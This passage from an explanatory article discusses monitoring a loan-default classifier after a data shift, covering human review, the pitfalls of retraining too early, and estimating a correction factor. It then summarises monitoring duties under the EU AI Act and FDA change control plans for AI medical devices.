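The same reviewers add errors before the shift and remove many after it. Review is therefore more useful when the system's error rate is high, provided the reviewers work as well as before. They may not if referrals triple and staff numbers don't. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of the systems they monitor.

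Reviewers also need information that the system didn't have. A loan officer who sees only the carpenter's tidy application form will probably approve him, as the classifier did. The officer can do better by asking whether the carpenter's employer still has work and whether the carpenter could afford the loan at the new interest rate. The bank can measure its reviewers' accuracy by adding some cases with known answers to their queue.

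### Why retraining too early is dangerous

The first data available for retraining after a shift can be misleading. Suppose the true twelve-month default rate has doubled from 3.6% to 7.2%, and a fifth of the defaults happen in the first three months. If an engineer retrains the classifier on three-month-old loans and counts every loan that hasn't defaulted as repaid, the default rate in the training data will be only 1.4%. The new model would then approve more applicants than the old one, even though the risk has doubled. If the engineer instead uses only loans that already have a final outcome, nearly all of them will be defaults, and the new model will reject almost everyone.

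Small groups also give imprecise default rates. If 4 of 40 recent borrowers from the building trade have defaulted, the observed rate is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 24%. A flexible model could fit this noise as if it were a pattern. The bank's caution also distorts the data, because the applicants it now rejects no longer appear in them.

Estimating a single correction factor takes much less data than training a new model. For 10,000 loans, the bank would normally expect 360 defaults in a year, including 72 in the first three months. If it counts 144 in those three months instead, it can estimate that the risk has doubled, with a standard error of about 0.17 on the factor of 2. It can then double the existing scores, at least for low-risk borrowers, while it collects enough complete outcomes to train a new model. This assumes that early defaults are still a fifth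 of the total and that the risk has risen by the same factor for everyone. Neither is certain, so the bank should keep checking the correction.

Before the bank relies on a retrained model, it should test the model on recent cases kept out of the training data and run it alongside the old one without acting on its output. A change that turns out to be temporary, like the four-day strike that emptied the cash machines, may not require retraining.

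### Monitoring duties in the European Union

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. Providers are organisations that develop a high-risk AI system, or have it developed, and supply it or use it under their own name. The monitoring is meant to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

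The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept this duty but changed the dates around it:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application, which covers Article 72 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring of individuals |
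| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for products covered by Annex I, including medical devices |

It is somewhat unclear when the monitoring duty begins. The amendment postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 72, which imposes the duty. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the duty as applicable to some Annex I products since 2 August 2026. It is hard to see how that works in practice before the classification rules apply, so a provider of such a product should take legal advice.

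If the imaginary bank built its own default classifier and lends to individuals in the EU, it is the provider and would need a monitoring plan. But a system already in use before the high-risk rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly (systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless). It isn't clear whether retraining the same type of model on newer data counts as a significant change. If it does, the exemption gives a bank a reason to keep an outdated model.

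Article 26 separately requires organisations that only use a high-risk system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report serious problems. This duty takes effect at the same time as the other postponed rules. Neither article sets an error threshold, a sample size or a schedule for labelling. The operator has to choose these, as a US bank does under guidance that sets no enforceable standards.

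### The FDA and medical devices that change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, including some AI software. A significant change to a device can require a new review, which makes frequent retraining slow. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one.

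The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends three parts for a predetermined change control plan: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a sepsis model, the plan might allow retraining on newer patients if the new version reaches a stated accuracy on a separate test set. The plan is voluntary, and a change outside it may still need its own review, even after a new disease appears.

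The plan also covers the manufacturer's changes to the device, not changes in a hospital's patients. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a gradual loss of accuracy may never produce an event that anyone links to the software. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift. A hospital therefore still has to arrange its own sample of confirmed diagnoses and decide when nurses should stop relying on the alerts.
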